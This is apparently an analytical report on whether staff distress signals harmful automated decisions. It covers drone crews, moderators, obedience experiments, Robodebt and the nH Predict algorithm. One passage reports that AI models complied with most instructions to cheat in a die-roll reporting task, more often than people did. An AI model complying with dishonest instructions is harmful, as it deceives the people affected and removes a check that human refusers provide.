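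### Drone crews and intelligence analysts

Researchers have studied armed drone crews, and the analysts who review battlefield video, more than any other group who inflict or watch harm through a screen. In most of this research, people chose the targets and flew the aircraft remotely, so it is evidence about remote killing and applies to AI decisions only by analogy.

Many drone crew members are worn out for reasons that have little to do with morality. According to Campo (2015), a 2011 Air Force study found that 14 to 26 percent of crew members were emotionally exhausted, mainly because of shift work and long hours.

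Campo, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown drones himself, interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons about how they responded to killing by remote strike, which all of them had done. After their first kill, 82 of them (74 percent) had a significant emotional response. The response was at least partly positive, such as pride or excitement, for 63 of the 111 (57 percent) and at least partly negative for 36 (32 percent). The negative feelings lasted more than 48 hours in 10 people (9 percent) and disrupted work or private life in 7 (6 percent).

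These percentages do not measure moral distress or moral injury, because Campo's categories do not separate a pilot who feels sad after a strike he believes was justified from one who believes he did wrong. The refusals are more informative. About 4 percent of the crew members, only four or so of the 111 sampled, had opted out of a strike because they did not want to kill. Half of these hid it from their commanders by manipulating the flying schedule, so official records could miss some of the strongest objections.

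Campo's sample may understate the harm. The participants were volunteers, and he had no access to crew members who had left flying duties after severe psychological trauma. An Air Force psychologist estimated that fewer than ten people had left for this reason in four years, about 0.2 percent of those who had flown. Campo promised anonymity, but some participants may still have been reluctant to confide in a senior officer.

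Crew members were three to seven times more likely to have a negative emotional response when friendly troops were in danger, or when a strike caused or nearly caused unintended harm, than after a first kill. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in questionnaires from about 370 drone personnel. Moral injury scores were most strongly linked to events that involved non-combatants and events for which people felt responsible. Those who felt supported by their leaders were less likely to feel betrayed.

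This mildly supports using distress as evidence. If long shifts were the only cause, distress would not depend on who was hit by a strike. But Colon Rivera and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of the events and their feelings, and they do not report how many had moral injury. They also suspect that those with the worst experiences are more likely to leave and so drop out of the data.

Intelligence analysts often see more than the crews do. KCUR (2017), a public radio station in Kansas City, reported on an Air Force survey of analysts who watch battlefield video. Nearly one in five had witnessed a rape within the past year, and some reported seeing more than 100 incidents of rape or torture. They had to keep watching because troops relied on them to spot threats. These figures don't measure how many analysts suffered because of what they saw.

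### Why distance did not protect them

Distance from danger removes operators' fear of being killed, but they can still suffer moral injury, which does not depend on that fear. Someone can do or witness terrible things from a cubicle in Nevada. People commonly assume that distant operators will suffer less, and Longo (2026) notes in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that some ethicists even defend remote and autonomous weapons on the ground that they should spare their operators guilt and trauma.

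Cameras also undo much of the effect of distance. A bomber pilot could fly away after dropping his bombs, but a drone crew has to keep watching. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) describes crews who see survivors carried off bleeding and bodies gathered into blankets. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of the Royal Air Force's Reaper drone crews, calls this closeness "visual intimacy" and considers whether it contributes to moral injury.

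Campo tested two explanations for distress among drone crews and found support for neither. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review from August 2026, gives both. The first, a popular one, is that crews who have watched a target's daily routine and family life may form a connection with him and feel more guilt after the strike. The second is that high-definition footage of the aftermath contributes to the distress. In Campo's study, crew members who had tracked a target for a long time reacted much like those who had not, and sharper video made no appreciable difference. His sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but his results cast some doubt on both explanations.

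Another reason may be that operators are in no danger. Longo, drawing on Christian Enemark's work, suggests that soldiers under fire usually feel the danger gives them moral permission to kill, and that operators lack this permission. In Campo's study, crew members whose squadrons did not usually socialise after a mission were more than three times as likely to report a negative response to their first strike. Talking to colleagues may help people make sense of what they have done, or the more sociable squadrons may have been better places to work.

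Rauch and Ansari's *Waging War from Remote Cubicles* uses the personal diaries of US drone personnel to study how the technology upset the meaning and morality of their work. The study helps explain what crews go through, but it is not designed to measure how many of them are distressed.

The crucial change with AI-assisted targeting is that software helps choose whom to attack. Campo predicted in 2015 that future crews might press "go" and then only monitor an aircraft while it killed dozens of people. He thought automating such choices deserved more debate than distance did. According to *Conscientious Centaurs*, some writers expect autonomous weapons to shield the people involved from the psychological burden of combat, while others worry that those people will become morally detached from the deaths. *Conscientious Centaurs* itself argues that they may become "enmeshed" with the machines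 and face new kinds of moral injury.

Longo raises a possibility that also applies to civilian systems. His report is mainly about drone swarms in disaster response, where software may help decide which survivors get attention first. Operators who come to doubt that the system's criteria are fair may end up distrusting the organisation that told them to rely on it. This would fully count as distress about an AI decision, but like the arguments about autonomous weapons, it is a reasoned prediction that still needs data from people who use such systems.

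### Moderators and other workers

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, often after software has flagged them. Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) argue in *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* that moral injury recurs in this line of work. They think it is worst among moderators and data labellers, who must comply with decisions they object to or lose their jobs. The article is an opinion piece in which they reason by analogy with combat veterans and call for research to test their claims.

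The article also cites lawsuits in Kenya, where moderators employed by the contractor Sama reviewed violent and sexual material for Meta and OpenAI. The moderators reported post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety, which are not necessarily signs of moral distress. A video may traumatise a moderator who is sure she was right to remove it. She would feel moral distress if, for example, the rules made her leave up a threat that she thought somebody would carry out.

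In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), several AI practitioners described "ethical fatigue", the strain of defending ethical goals in organisations that do not value them. One said, "You get tired of bringing up fairness" when every meeting ends with performance targets and deadlines. But these practitioners shape AI systems and do not carry out the decisions, unlike a call screener at a child welfare agency who has to act on a risk score, or a worker who takes instructions from an AI agent. Neither the moderators' lawsuits nor the practitioners' fatigue can show how often people who carry out AI decisions feel moral distress.

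### Why the figures vary so much

Even for moral injury in general, published rates depend heavily on what researchers count. Skeadas and colleagues state that at least half of combat veterans show signs of moral injury. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* cites a survey of 1,232 veterans, health workers and first responders in which 47.3 percent had been exposed to events that could cause moral injury. The Swedish study of veterans, *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, found that 26 percent (504 people) had faced a morally challenging situation while deployed. Only 8 of those 504 (1.6 percent) scored above the cutoff for moral injury. These were different groups, but much of the gap between 50 percent and 1.6 percent probably comes from the difference between facing a troubling situation and suffering lasting harm from it.

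Any figure for operators would also depend on what was measured. A union could honestly report that a third of its members disagree with an algorithm, while a hospital could honestly report that hardly any of its staff have moral injury. To find the rate of moral distress itself, researchers would need a representative sample of people who carry out AI decisions. They would have to ask these people about particular decisions, including whether they thought each one was wrong and what would have happened if they had refused. Researchers would also need the total number of decisions, because ten distressing cases in a week would be 20% of the decisions in a system that handles fifty, but 0.02% in one that handles fifty thousand.

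None of the studies of nurses, drone crews or moderators meets these conditions, so none gives a reliable estimate of how common distress is. The US government regards the matter as open even for drone crews, the most studied group. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Secretary of Defense to find out to what extent drone operators and intelligence staff suffer from moral injury, burnout and other conditions.

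## Does following a machine make people feel less responsible?

Following a machine can make people feel less responsible, especially when the machine leaves them only one option. If following it also makes them less distressed, a harmful AI system could run for years without upsetting the people who carry out its decisions.

Suppose ten benefits officers each have an independent 50 percent chance of becoming distressed when they carry out wrongful decisions. If the decisions were wrongful, the chance that all ten would stay calm is about 1 in 1,000, so their calm would be strong evidence that the decisions were sound. But if the software has numbed the officers and each has only a 5 percent chance of distress, all ten would stay calm about 60 percent of the time even when the decisions were wrongful, so their calm would be weak evidence. Numbness could explain why the over-trusting nurses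 in the Timișoara survey reported the least moral distress, but they may also have had less to be distressed about.

### How people disengage

The psychologist Albert Bandura coined the term "moral disengagement" for the mental processes by which people stop feeling responsible for harm they help cause. Four of these processes could easily affect someone who carries out AI decisions.

One way people come to feel less responsible is through displaced responsibility, where they treat an authority as the real author of the act. A benefits officer who tells a family that the system stopped their payments may come to believe that she did nothing herself. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may excuse harmful outcomes by saying that "the system decided", and may defer to a system more readily when it appears authoritative or human-like.

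Responsibility can also spread across many people. Engineers built the fraud model, a manager chose the score at which payments stop, and the officer sent the letter. If each of them feels only a small share of the responsibility, that share may be too small to make any of them object.

Distance from the people affected makes harm easier to ignore. An officer who works through a list of case numbers, for example, never sees a family's empty fridge. Physical distance alone did not protect drone crews from distress, so how much a person sees matters more.

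Neutral language may have a similar effect. It is easier to "adjust an entitlement" than to stop a family's food money, and the officer may only have to click a button marked "process". None of the experiments described below varied the wording people saw, so the effect of such labels on operators is a plausible guess.

Someone who feels less responsible may be right. An officer who could not have refused bears less responsibility than one who could have. But an accurate belief that the decision wasn't up to her could be as much of a problem as an excuse for anyone who hopes to learn about the system from her distress, since either could reduce that distress.

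### When a machine restricts people's choices

Two experiments by Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues (2025), in *It's not my responsibility*, come closest to an operator's situation, because participants had to work within limits set by a machine. They did simulated jobs with an algorithmic decision system that gave some of them less freedom to decide than others. In the first experiment (276 people), those with less freedom more often acted unethically, in ways that benefited the organisation at customers' expense. In the second (256 people), those with less freedom felt less personally responsible for the bad consequences of their decisions and placed the responsibility on an authority, which could be a person or the technology itself.

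Everyone in these experiments worked with an algorithm, so the results show what happens when people lose autonomy, but not that software is worse than a strict human supervisor. Many employers use software to restrict their staff, though, and these results suggest that doing so could lead to more bad decisions and fewer people troubled by them.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) looked at how much choice people need to feel responsible. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten videos the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. Some participants could pick any of the six. For others, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last round every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.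 Participants then rated their responsibility from 1 to 7.

People with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action also thought they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about the situation. In effect, they were obeying a machine, while the others were supervising one with its help. Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not have saved the drone.

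It is less clear whom or what participants held responsible instead. They held the drone's developer about equally responsible regardless of the choices they had. According to the paper's abstract, their ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change either, but the results section reports a significant difference between participants who had one available action and those who had six.

Advice from a machine influences people less than an interface that disables an option, and the evidence on whether advice makes them feel less responsible is mixed. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be harmed. They sometimes worked alone, sometimes with an aggressive AI and sometimes with a cautious one. The AI's input influenced their choices in morally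 difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. Yet an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results, rose in the difficult cases. The cadets may have felt very much in control while deciding but still assigned the AI part of the responsibility when asked.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, found that the advice prompted participants to reason further, and that those who changed their decisions cited their own reasons. It also warns that people who rely on such advice may shift responsibility away from themselves. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who faced a human majority that disagreed with them described pressure and anxiety. One participant who had seen an AI's reasoning said, "I felt that the authorship was mine".

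*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* reports that AI assistance did not significantly change people's decisions to shoot or hold fire in straightforward situations where they trusted their own eyes. A claims reviewer who sees only a score might defer to the machine more than a nurse at the bedside, who can often trust her own eyes.

### When the orders come from a person

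The most detailed experiments on obedience and responsibility involve people who obey other people. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016), volunteers worked in pairs. One volunteer could earn a little money by pressing a key that took money from the other or, in a smaller group, gave her a painful electric shock. In some rounds this volunteer freely chose which key to press, and in others the experimenter stood beside her and told her which one.

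Each key press also produced a tone after a short delay, and she had to estimate the delay. People tend to perceive the gap between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than it is, so the researchers treated longer estimates as a sign of a weaker sense of agency. The average estimate was 370 milliseconds when people chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. In a second experiment, people rated their responsibility at 87 percent when they chose freely and 35 percent under orders. Their brains' electrical response to the tone was also about a quarter smaller under orders.

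Orders weakened the sense of agency whether or not they required the person to cause harm. If AI instructions have the same effect, an operator's sense of agency may be low all day, including during the one harmful decision among hundreds of routine ones.

Time estimates, the indirect measure, are less dependable than the ratings. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* found longer time estimates under orders even when participants never had to swap places with the victim. But Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, found no average difference in time estimates with and without orders among 25 people who did the task in a brain scanner. These participants still reported much less responsibility under orders (316 compared with 855 on the researchers' scale). People may have a motive to understate their responsibility when they have hurt someone, which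 is why the researchers wanted an indirect measure. The evidence best supports the conclusion that people who follow orders say they feel less responsible; it is less certain that they experience the action differently at the time.

*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested whether responsibility passes to the person who gives the orders. In groups of three, 36 women took turns as commander, agent and victim. Agents rated their responsibility at 89 percent when they chose freely and 41 percent under orders. Commanders rated theirs at 82 percent. But commanders' time estimates, an indirect measure of the sense of agency, were the same as when they merely watched someone else decide. Agents who followed orders also had a weak sense of agency on this measure. Commanders ordered slightly more shocks than they gave when they had to press the key themselves (an average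 of 31.6 out of 60, compared with 29.2).

These findings do not establish that obedience removes distress. A nurse can feel moral distress about an act while believing that her manager is to blame for it. In the 2018 experiment, participants generally wrote that they "felt bad" about the shocks, although their average rating was only just above the middle of the scale. The researchers did not ask separately about ordered and freely chosen shocks, so the results do not show whether obeying made people feel less bad. The volunteers were also not in a position like a nurse's, since everyone had agreed to the shocks and nobody reported distress afterwards. The drop in felt responsibility is well supported, but the idea that it reduces moral distress is an inference that still needs a direct test.

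### When people give the orders to a machine

Some people use machines to do things they would hesitate to do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who instruct a machine. These people resemble the manager who sets up an AI system more than the officer who carries out its decisions. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned more for higher reported numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they told a machine exactly which number to report for each roll, about 75 percent asked for honest reports. This fell to about 50 percent when they chose example data to train the machine, and to about 15 percent when they only set a dial between accuracy and profit.

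The dial let people profit from lies without explicitly asking for them. Similarly, a manager who tells a system to "reduce fraud losses" may get wrongful refusals that he would have been ashamed to order individually. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions, but the answers showed no clear pattern, so the experiment does not show that people who delegated felt less guilty.

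Köbis and his colleagues also passed written instructions to other people and to several AI models from 2023 and 2024. The people complied with only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing lost them money. The models complied with about 60 to 95 percent. The people were taking instructions from other people in a low-stakes game, but many of them clearly did not become indifferent to cheating. An organisation that replaces its staff with software therefore loses people who might have refused such instructions, as well as people who might have become distressed.

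In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who chose to involve an AI in deciding how much money to share with a stranger gave significantly less. More generous people were more likely to use the AI, perhaps because they would have felt worse about being selfish on their own. In the 2016 experiment on orders, more empathetic participants also lost more of their sense of agency when their action hurt someone. Conscientious people may have the most to gain from disengaging, which would be a problem for oversight that relies on them to report harm.

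Reflection can restore some of the responsibility. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two experiments in which people instructed a computer, which then acted. On an indirect measure, participants had a sense of agency for the computer's first action but not for the final outcome. When asked afterwards, however, they judged that they had caused the outcome, provided that it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. The researchers conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility should get them to stop and think rather than rely on instinct. If operators react in the same way, some will feel nothing while they work and become distressed only later, when they learn what happened to the people affected.

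### What onlookers feel

People who only hear about a harmful decision tend to be less angry if an algorithm made it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues call this the algorithmic outrage deficit in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Across eight studies, people considered cases of discrimination against women in hiring. One study, of 240 Americans, drew on an Amazon recruitment tool that penalised applicants for phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and other samples included technology workers in Norway. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was motivated by prejudice. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable.

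The results apply to operators only indirectly, because the participants neither instructed an algorithm nor obeyed one. A recruiter who notices that hiring software keeps rejecting women may be less alarmed than if her manager were rejecting them. If she objects, others may also take her complaint less seriously.

Onlookers sometimes put most of the blame on the person. In one scenario in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI tells a person to generate money and the person decides to do it by hacking banks. Participants gave the person an average blame rating of 94 and the AI 25. When the roles were reversed, they put more of the blame on the AI. This scenario is a poor match for an officer who follows a protocol, because the person chose the crime freely. But if onlookers tend to blame whoever performs the harmful act, operators may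 get blame that belongs to the people who designed or bought the system.

### Operators who feel too responsible

Devitt (2022) worries about both numbness and excessive guilt among soldiers who work with AI. She borrows Aristotle's idea that a virtue is a mean between two extremes, and places moral engagement between moral disengagement and moral injury. Disengaged operators feel too little responsibility, engaged operators feel a fitting amount, and injured operators feel more than is reasonable for someone who was one part of a large system.

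Devitt describes two ways people who work with AI could suffer moral injury. An *extreme moral witness* sees the humanity of a target so vividly that harming them violates the operator's beliefs. Someone in a *moral crumple zone*, a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, takes the blame for a failure that was only partly under their control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Devitt's example is the bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The US military punished twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, but according to Devitt nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the human and technical systems that led to the bombing.

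Devitt also discusses a civilian case in which an operator became the "locus of blame". In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's software kept changing how it classified her, and the car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one the year before, and the operator was looking at her phone. She faced criminal liability, unlike Uber. Devitt accepts that the operator could have prevented the death by watching the road. But researchers have known since the Second World War that people's attention drifts when they monitor a machine that rarely fails, and Devitt thinks organisations should plan for this.

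Both cases show how others can blame an operator too much, which is different from an operator blaming herself. Devitt expects blame from others to lead to self-blame, and it may, but an operator could also become angry at the company, which would fit Shay's version of moral injury. Devitt's scale, which runs from too little responsibility to too much, has no obvious place for someone who judges her own share correctly and feels betrayed. It is still a useful reminder that calm staff and guilt-ridden staff can both be signs of a badly designed system. Devitt also cautions that most drone pilots do not develop moral injury.

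### What could decide which way a person goes

*Freedom to act* has the best evidence. In the drone oversight experiment, people felt less responsible only when they had a single option, so an organisation could probably remove some bad options without making staff feel less responsible. Faas and colleagues warn against leaving people with a pseudo-choice, such as one between a suitable action and a plainly unsuitable one. A nurse who is formally allowed to override an alert but expects to be punished for it is in a similar position. She may feel guilty for not overriding it, even though she was hardly free to, while an officer who has no override at all may feel uninvolved in the decision. This makes distress harder to use as a warning, because the people with the least freedom are the most likely to be forced into acts they think are wrong, but may also be the most likely to stop feeling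 responsible for them.

*Contact with those affected* should make disengagement harder, but it does not cancel the effect of orders. In the 2018 experiment, the agent and victim sat face to face, but agents following orders still felt less than half as responsible as when they chose freely. Too much contact can also harm operators. Devitt suggests that AI could limit how much disturbing footage each operator sees, or divide it among a team. This might protect operators, but a team that sees too little of the results would lose its best chance of noticing that a system is hurting the wrong people.

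Professional identity can make people feel more or less responsible. *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses* holds that the responsible use of AI in a clinic "lies squarely with the human actor", meaning the nurse. A nurse who accepts this is unlikely to shrug off a harmful alert, but she may blame herself for a fault in software she did not choose. Soldiers learn that obedience is part of the job. According to *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone.

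What a profession teaches may matter more than how strict it is. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) repeated the shock task with soldiers and students. Junior cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilian students, even when free to choose. Senior cadets, whose training prepares them to answer for their decisions, had a stronger sense of agency in free choices than privates.

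The effect of *repetition* is the hardest to judge. The researchers think that long service as a subordinate weakens the sense of agency, so operators would become more numb with practice. Under Epstein and Hamric's crescendo effect, each distressing episode would instead leave people more sensitive to the next. The military study compared different groups at one point in time, so it can't show that anyone changed. It did find that junior cadets who stayed in the military had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. If operators follow the same pattern, the workforce could become more numb over the years even if no individual operator does.

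## Did staff distress come before known failures of automated decisions?

In two well-documented cases, staff objected to an automated system years before anyone stopped or restrained it. One is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The other is nH Predict, an American algorithm that estimates how long elderly patients will need to stay in a nursing home. Former staff of naviHealth, the company behind it, say that managers treated its estimates as deadlines. But in both cases, lawyers or judges had found problems before the earliest staff objections on record. Both cases are famous because they went wrong, so we cannot tell from them how often distressed staff are right.

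### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, had compared the earnings people declared with the annual totals their employers gave the tax office. When the figures differed a lot, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year.

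In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, using as little staff time as possible. Recipients now had to explain the differences themselves, some of which were up to five years old. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the annual total, the department divided that total evenly across the fortnights in which they had supposedly worked and treated the average as their actual income. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, later investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

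Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, and truthfully declares that she is earning nothing, so she owes nothing. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight over the full 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), she appears to have been overpaid by 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200 in each fortnight she claimed. Over 13 fortnights that makes A$2,600, and a 10 percent penalty raises it to A$2,860.

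Robodebt was rule-based automation, not machine learning. The software compared two figures and applied a fixed formula, so anyone with a calculator could have reproduced the mistake. The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand.

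### What Robodebt staff said and felt

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, became concerned in 2015 that the new process could not gather the information she needed to investigate a case properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and the department's compliance help desk, and then her director and assistant director. The department launched the online version later that year, and by 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people through that system.

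That same week Kathryn Campbell, the department's most senior official, emailed staff to say that nothing had changed in how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor knew this was wrong and wrote back that someone was misleading Campbell. She described herself as a loyal employee who had "only ever raised concerns in-house". The Attorney-General's Department dates her reply to 25 January, while The Canberra Times dates it to February. Senior officials met Taylor and assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change. The Commission later found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

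The government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. That was roughly three years and nine months after Taylor's first warnings, and about two years and nine months after her email to Campbell.

Taylor's 2016 warnings show that she objected, but the published accounts contain little about how she felt at the time. The Guardian's *Centrelink staff told not to fix mistakes in debt notices* (2017), based on an anonymous letter from another employee, is a clearer early record of distress. The employee wrote that compliance officers were "struggling daily with our consciences" and had repeatedly told the help desk that what they were doing was wrong. A departmental spokesman responded that "some staff do not welcome technology driven change". By then the scheme had been in the news for weeks, so the letter came after the scandal had begun.

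Taren Preston, a Centrelink social worker, returned from maternity leave after the scheme had started. She told the Commission that compliance officers used to take extreme care to get every dollar right, but the new calculations "did not make mathematical sense", Bannister reports in *'So sad, too bad' response to robodebt impacts*. When she told senior officers how distressed people were, they answered, "so sad, too bad". Her caseload doubled, and more of her colleagues came to her in distress.

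Other employees wrote to the Commission anonymously, and Johnson (2023) quotes several of them in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*. One said staff at a service centre had objected to averaging from the first day, and that managers told them to "shut up and just do our job". Another loved the work but resigned because they could not bear "actively hurting people". This is close to the textbook definition of moral distress, because they thought the scheme was wrong and saw no way to stay without taking part.

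A third employee became burnt out, drank at lunch and stopped questioning decisions that were plainly wrong. They were so ashamed that they let callers abuse them, and wrote, "To this day I think I deserved it". Shame about oneself that lasts for years looks more like moral injury than moral distress. Distress can also silence workers, so a manager who counted objections would have seen this employee's objections stop just as the harm to the employee got worse.

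In its report's chapter on employees, the Commission found that the scheme had increased their workload, damaged morale and left some feeling that they might give people incorrect advice. One employee had listened to several suicide attempts over the phone and was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Like the content moderators' trauma, this does not show that the person thought the decisions were wrong. The Commission also cautioned that the staff who gave evidence might not be typical.

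### Who else had warned the government

Staff were neither the first to object to averaging nor the only ones. The timeline below comes from the Commission's findings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advise that averaging may not fit the law | Human Services officials remove references to averaging from their proposal |
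| Early 2016 | Taylor raises her concerns with her managers | The department launches the online system |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, writes to the minister | The minister fixes some practical problems but keeps averaging |
| January or February 2017 | Taylor emails Campbell | Officials meet her, and the scheme continues |
| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The department neither appeals nor changes its practice |
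| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice is that averaging is not permissible | The Department of Social Services pays the bill but does not act on the advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's top lawyers, advises that averaging alone cannot establish a debt | The government abandons the practice in November |

Two recipients took the government to court in 2019, after the distress of its own staff had not been enough to stop the scheme. Their cases led to the Solicitor-General's advice, and the government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

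The department's lawyers had already told its leaders most of what Taylor could have told them about the law. But she knew from her own casework how the scheme worked in practice, and she could have told ministers that the Cabinet proposal's promise of "no change to how income is assessed" was false. Her warning would have been far more useful to someone who had believed that promise than to officials who had helped to write it.

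The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations about listening to staff. Recommendation 13.1 calls for "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff when Services Australia, the department's successor, designs and introduces new programs. Recommendation 13.2 calls for better ways for staff to give feedback, and for managers to review it and respond. Both leave the feedback with the organisation, whose leaders had chosen to continue the scheme. Recommendation 17.2 suggests that the government consider setting up a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. It does not mention staff reports, but such a body could receive them.

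### naviHealth and nH Predict

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Many of its insurers hire naviHealth to manage patients' care after a hospital stay. The company's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of six million earlier patients. It estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing home and gives a target discharge date.

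A naviHealth case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, runs the algorithm, gathers the medical records and decides whether to request more time. One of the company's physicians then decides whether the insurer should keep paying. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated this process for STAT, a health news outlet, using internal documents and interviews with former staff, most of them anonymous. Several had found the algorithm helpful but objected to changes made after UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Managers began to question employees who repeatedly asked for stays beyond the date the algorithm predicted, and sometimes suggested that they needed retraining.

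In 2021, staff covering at least two states complained internally that the company was cutting off payment for patients they had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told staff to keep documenting their cases. The company later told STAT that it was unaware of these complaints, so the supervisor may not have passed them on. A lawyer for Medicare patients cautioned that nobody could tell whether the denials were unlawful without the full details of each case.

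The company then set numerical targets. In 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' total time in nursing homes within 3 percent of the algorithm's predictions, and in 2023 within 1 percent. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for 103 days under the 2022 target but only 101 under the 2023 target. If one of them caught pneumonia and needed an extra week, the case manager would have to cut six days from the other nine patients' stays to meet that 2023 target.

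Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was one of these case managers. A 78-year-old man could not yet climb his stairs after knee surgery, and a manager once told her to ask his nursing home whether it had trained him to go up and down them on his bottom. "I felt terrible," she recalled. She found it hard to meet the eyes of patients who knew her visit meant they would soon lose their funding. The company fired her in 2023 for missing her targets and for late paperwork.

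According to Ross and Herman, the pressure put Lynch in a "moral crisis". KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024) attributes this phrase to "some" UnitedHealth employees, but in the original article it describes only her. Others described similar feelings. One former reviewer felt like part of a gear "grinding out savings", and three former case managers said certain patients' stories still haunted them. Lynch had reason to resent an employer that fired her, but the internal documents confirm the targets she complained about.

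UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses the tool to decide coverage. It says that medical directors make every denial according to Medicare's rules, and that the 1 percent target was only one of several performance measures. Physicians may well have made the final decision in every case, but the algorithm can still affect coverage if a case manager who fears missing her target stops asking them for more time.

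It is hard to say how long staff waited for a change, because there was no single halt. STAT published its first article in March 2023, and a Senate subcommittee began to investigate. On 8 November 2023, naviHealth relaxed separate rules on which patients its frontline staff could approve for nursing home care, which it attributed to an internal review. From January 2024, federal rules required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and not to rely on software that ignores them. Even partial changes therefore came two to three years after the 2021 complaints, and journalists and regulators probably deserve more credit for them than the company's own procedures.

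As with Robodebt, people outside the company had seen problems earlier. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, lost her funding in 2019, the day after the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days ran out. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". In November 2020, another judge ordered UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, to pay for a woman whose funding had ended soon after the predicted date. Staff saw denials accumulate across many patients, while each judge considered only one.

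### Why successful appeals are not an error rate

Patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth soon after STAT's November 2023 article, and UnitedHealth was still facing a class action in 2026, according to the technology website hrimtech. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90 percent of appealed denials are overturned. This figure covers only the denials that patients appeal, so it doesn't show that the algorithm is wrong 90 percent of the time, as people sometimes assume.

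Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, and patients appeal 50 and win 45, a success rate of 90 percent. Nobody has reviewed the other 950, so even if the appeals were decided correctly, the true error rate could be anywhere from 4.5 percent to 99.5 percent. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the success rate may overstate the error rate across all denials. But the patients who are too ill or confused to appeal may be the ones who most need care.

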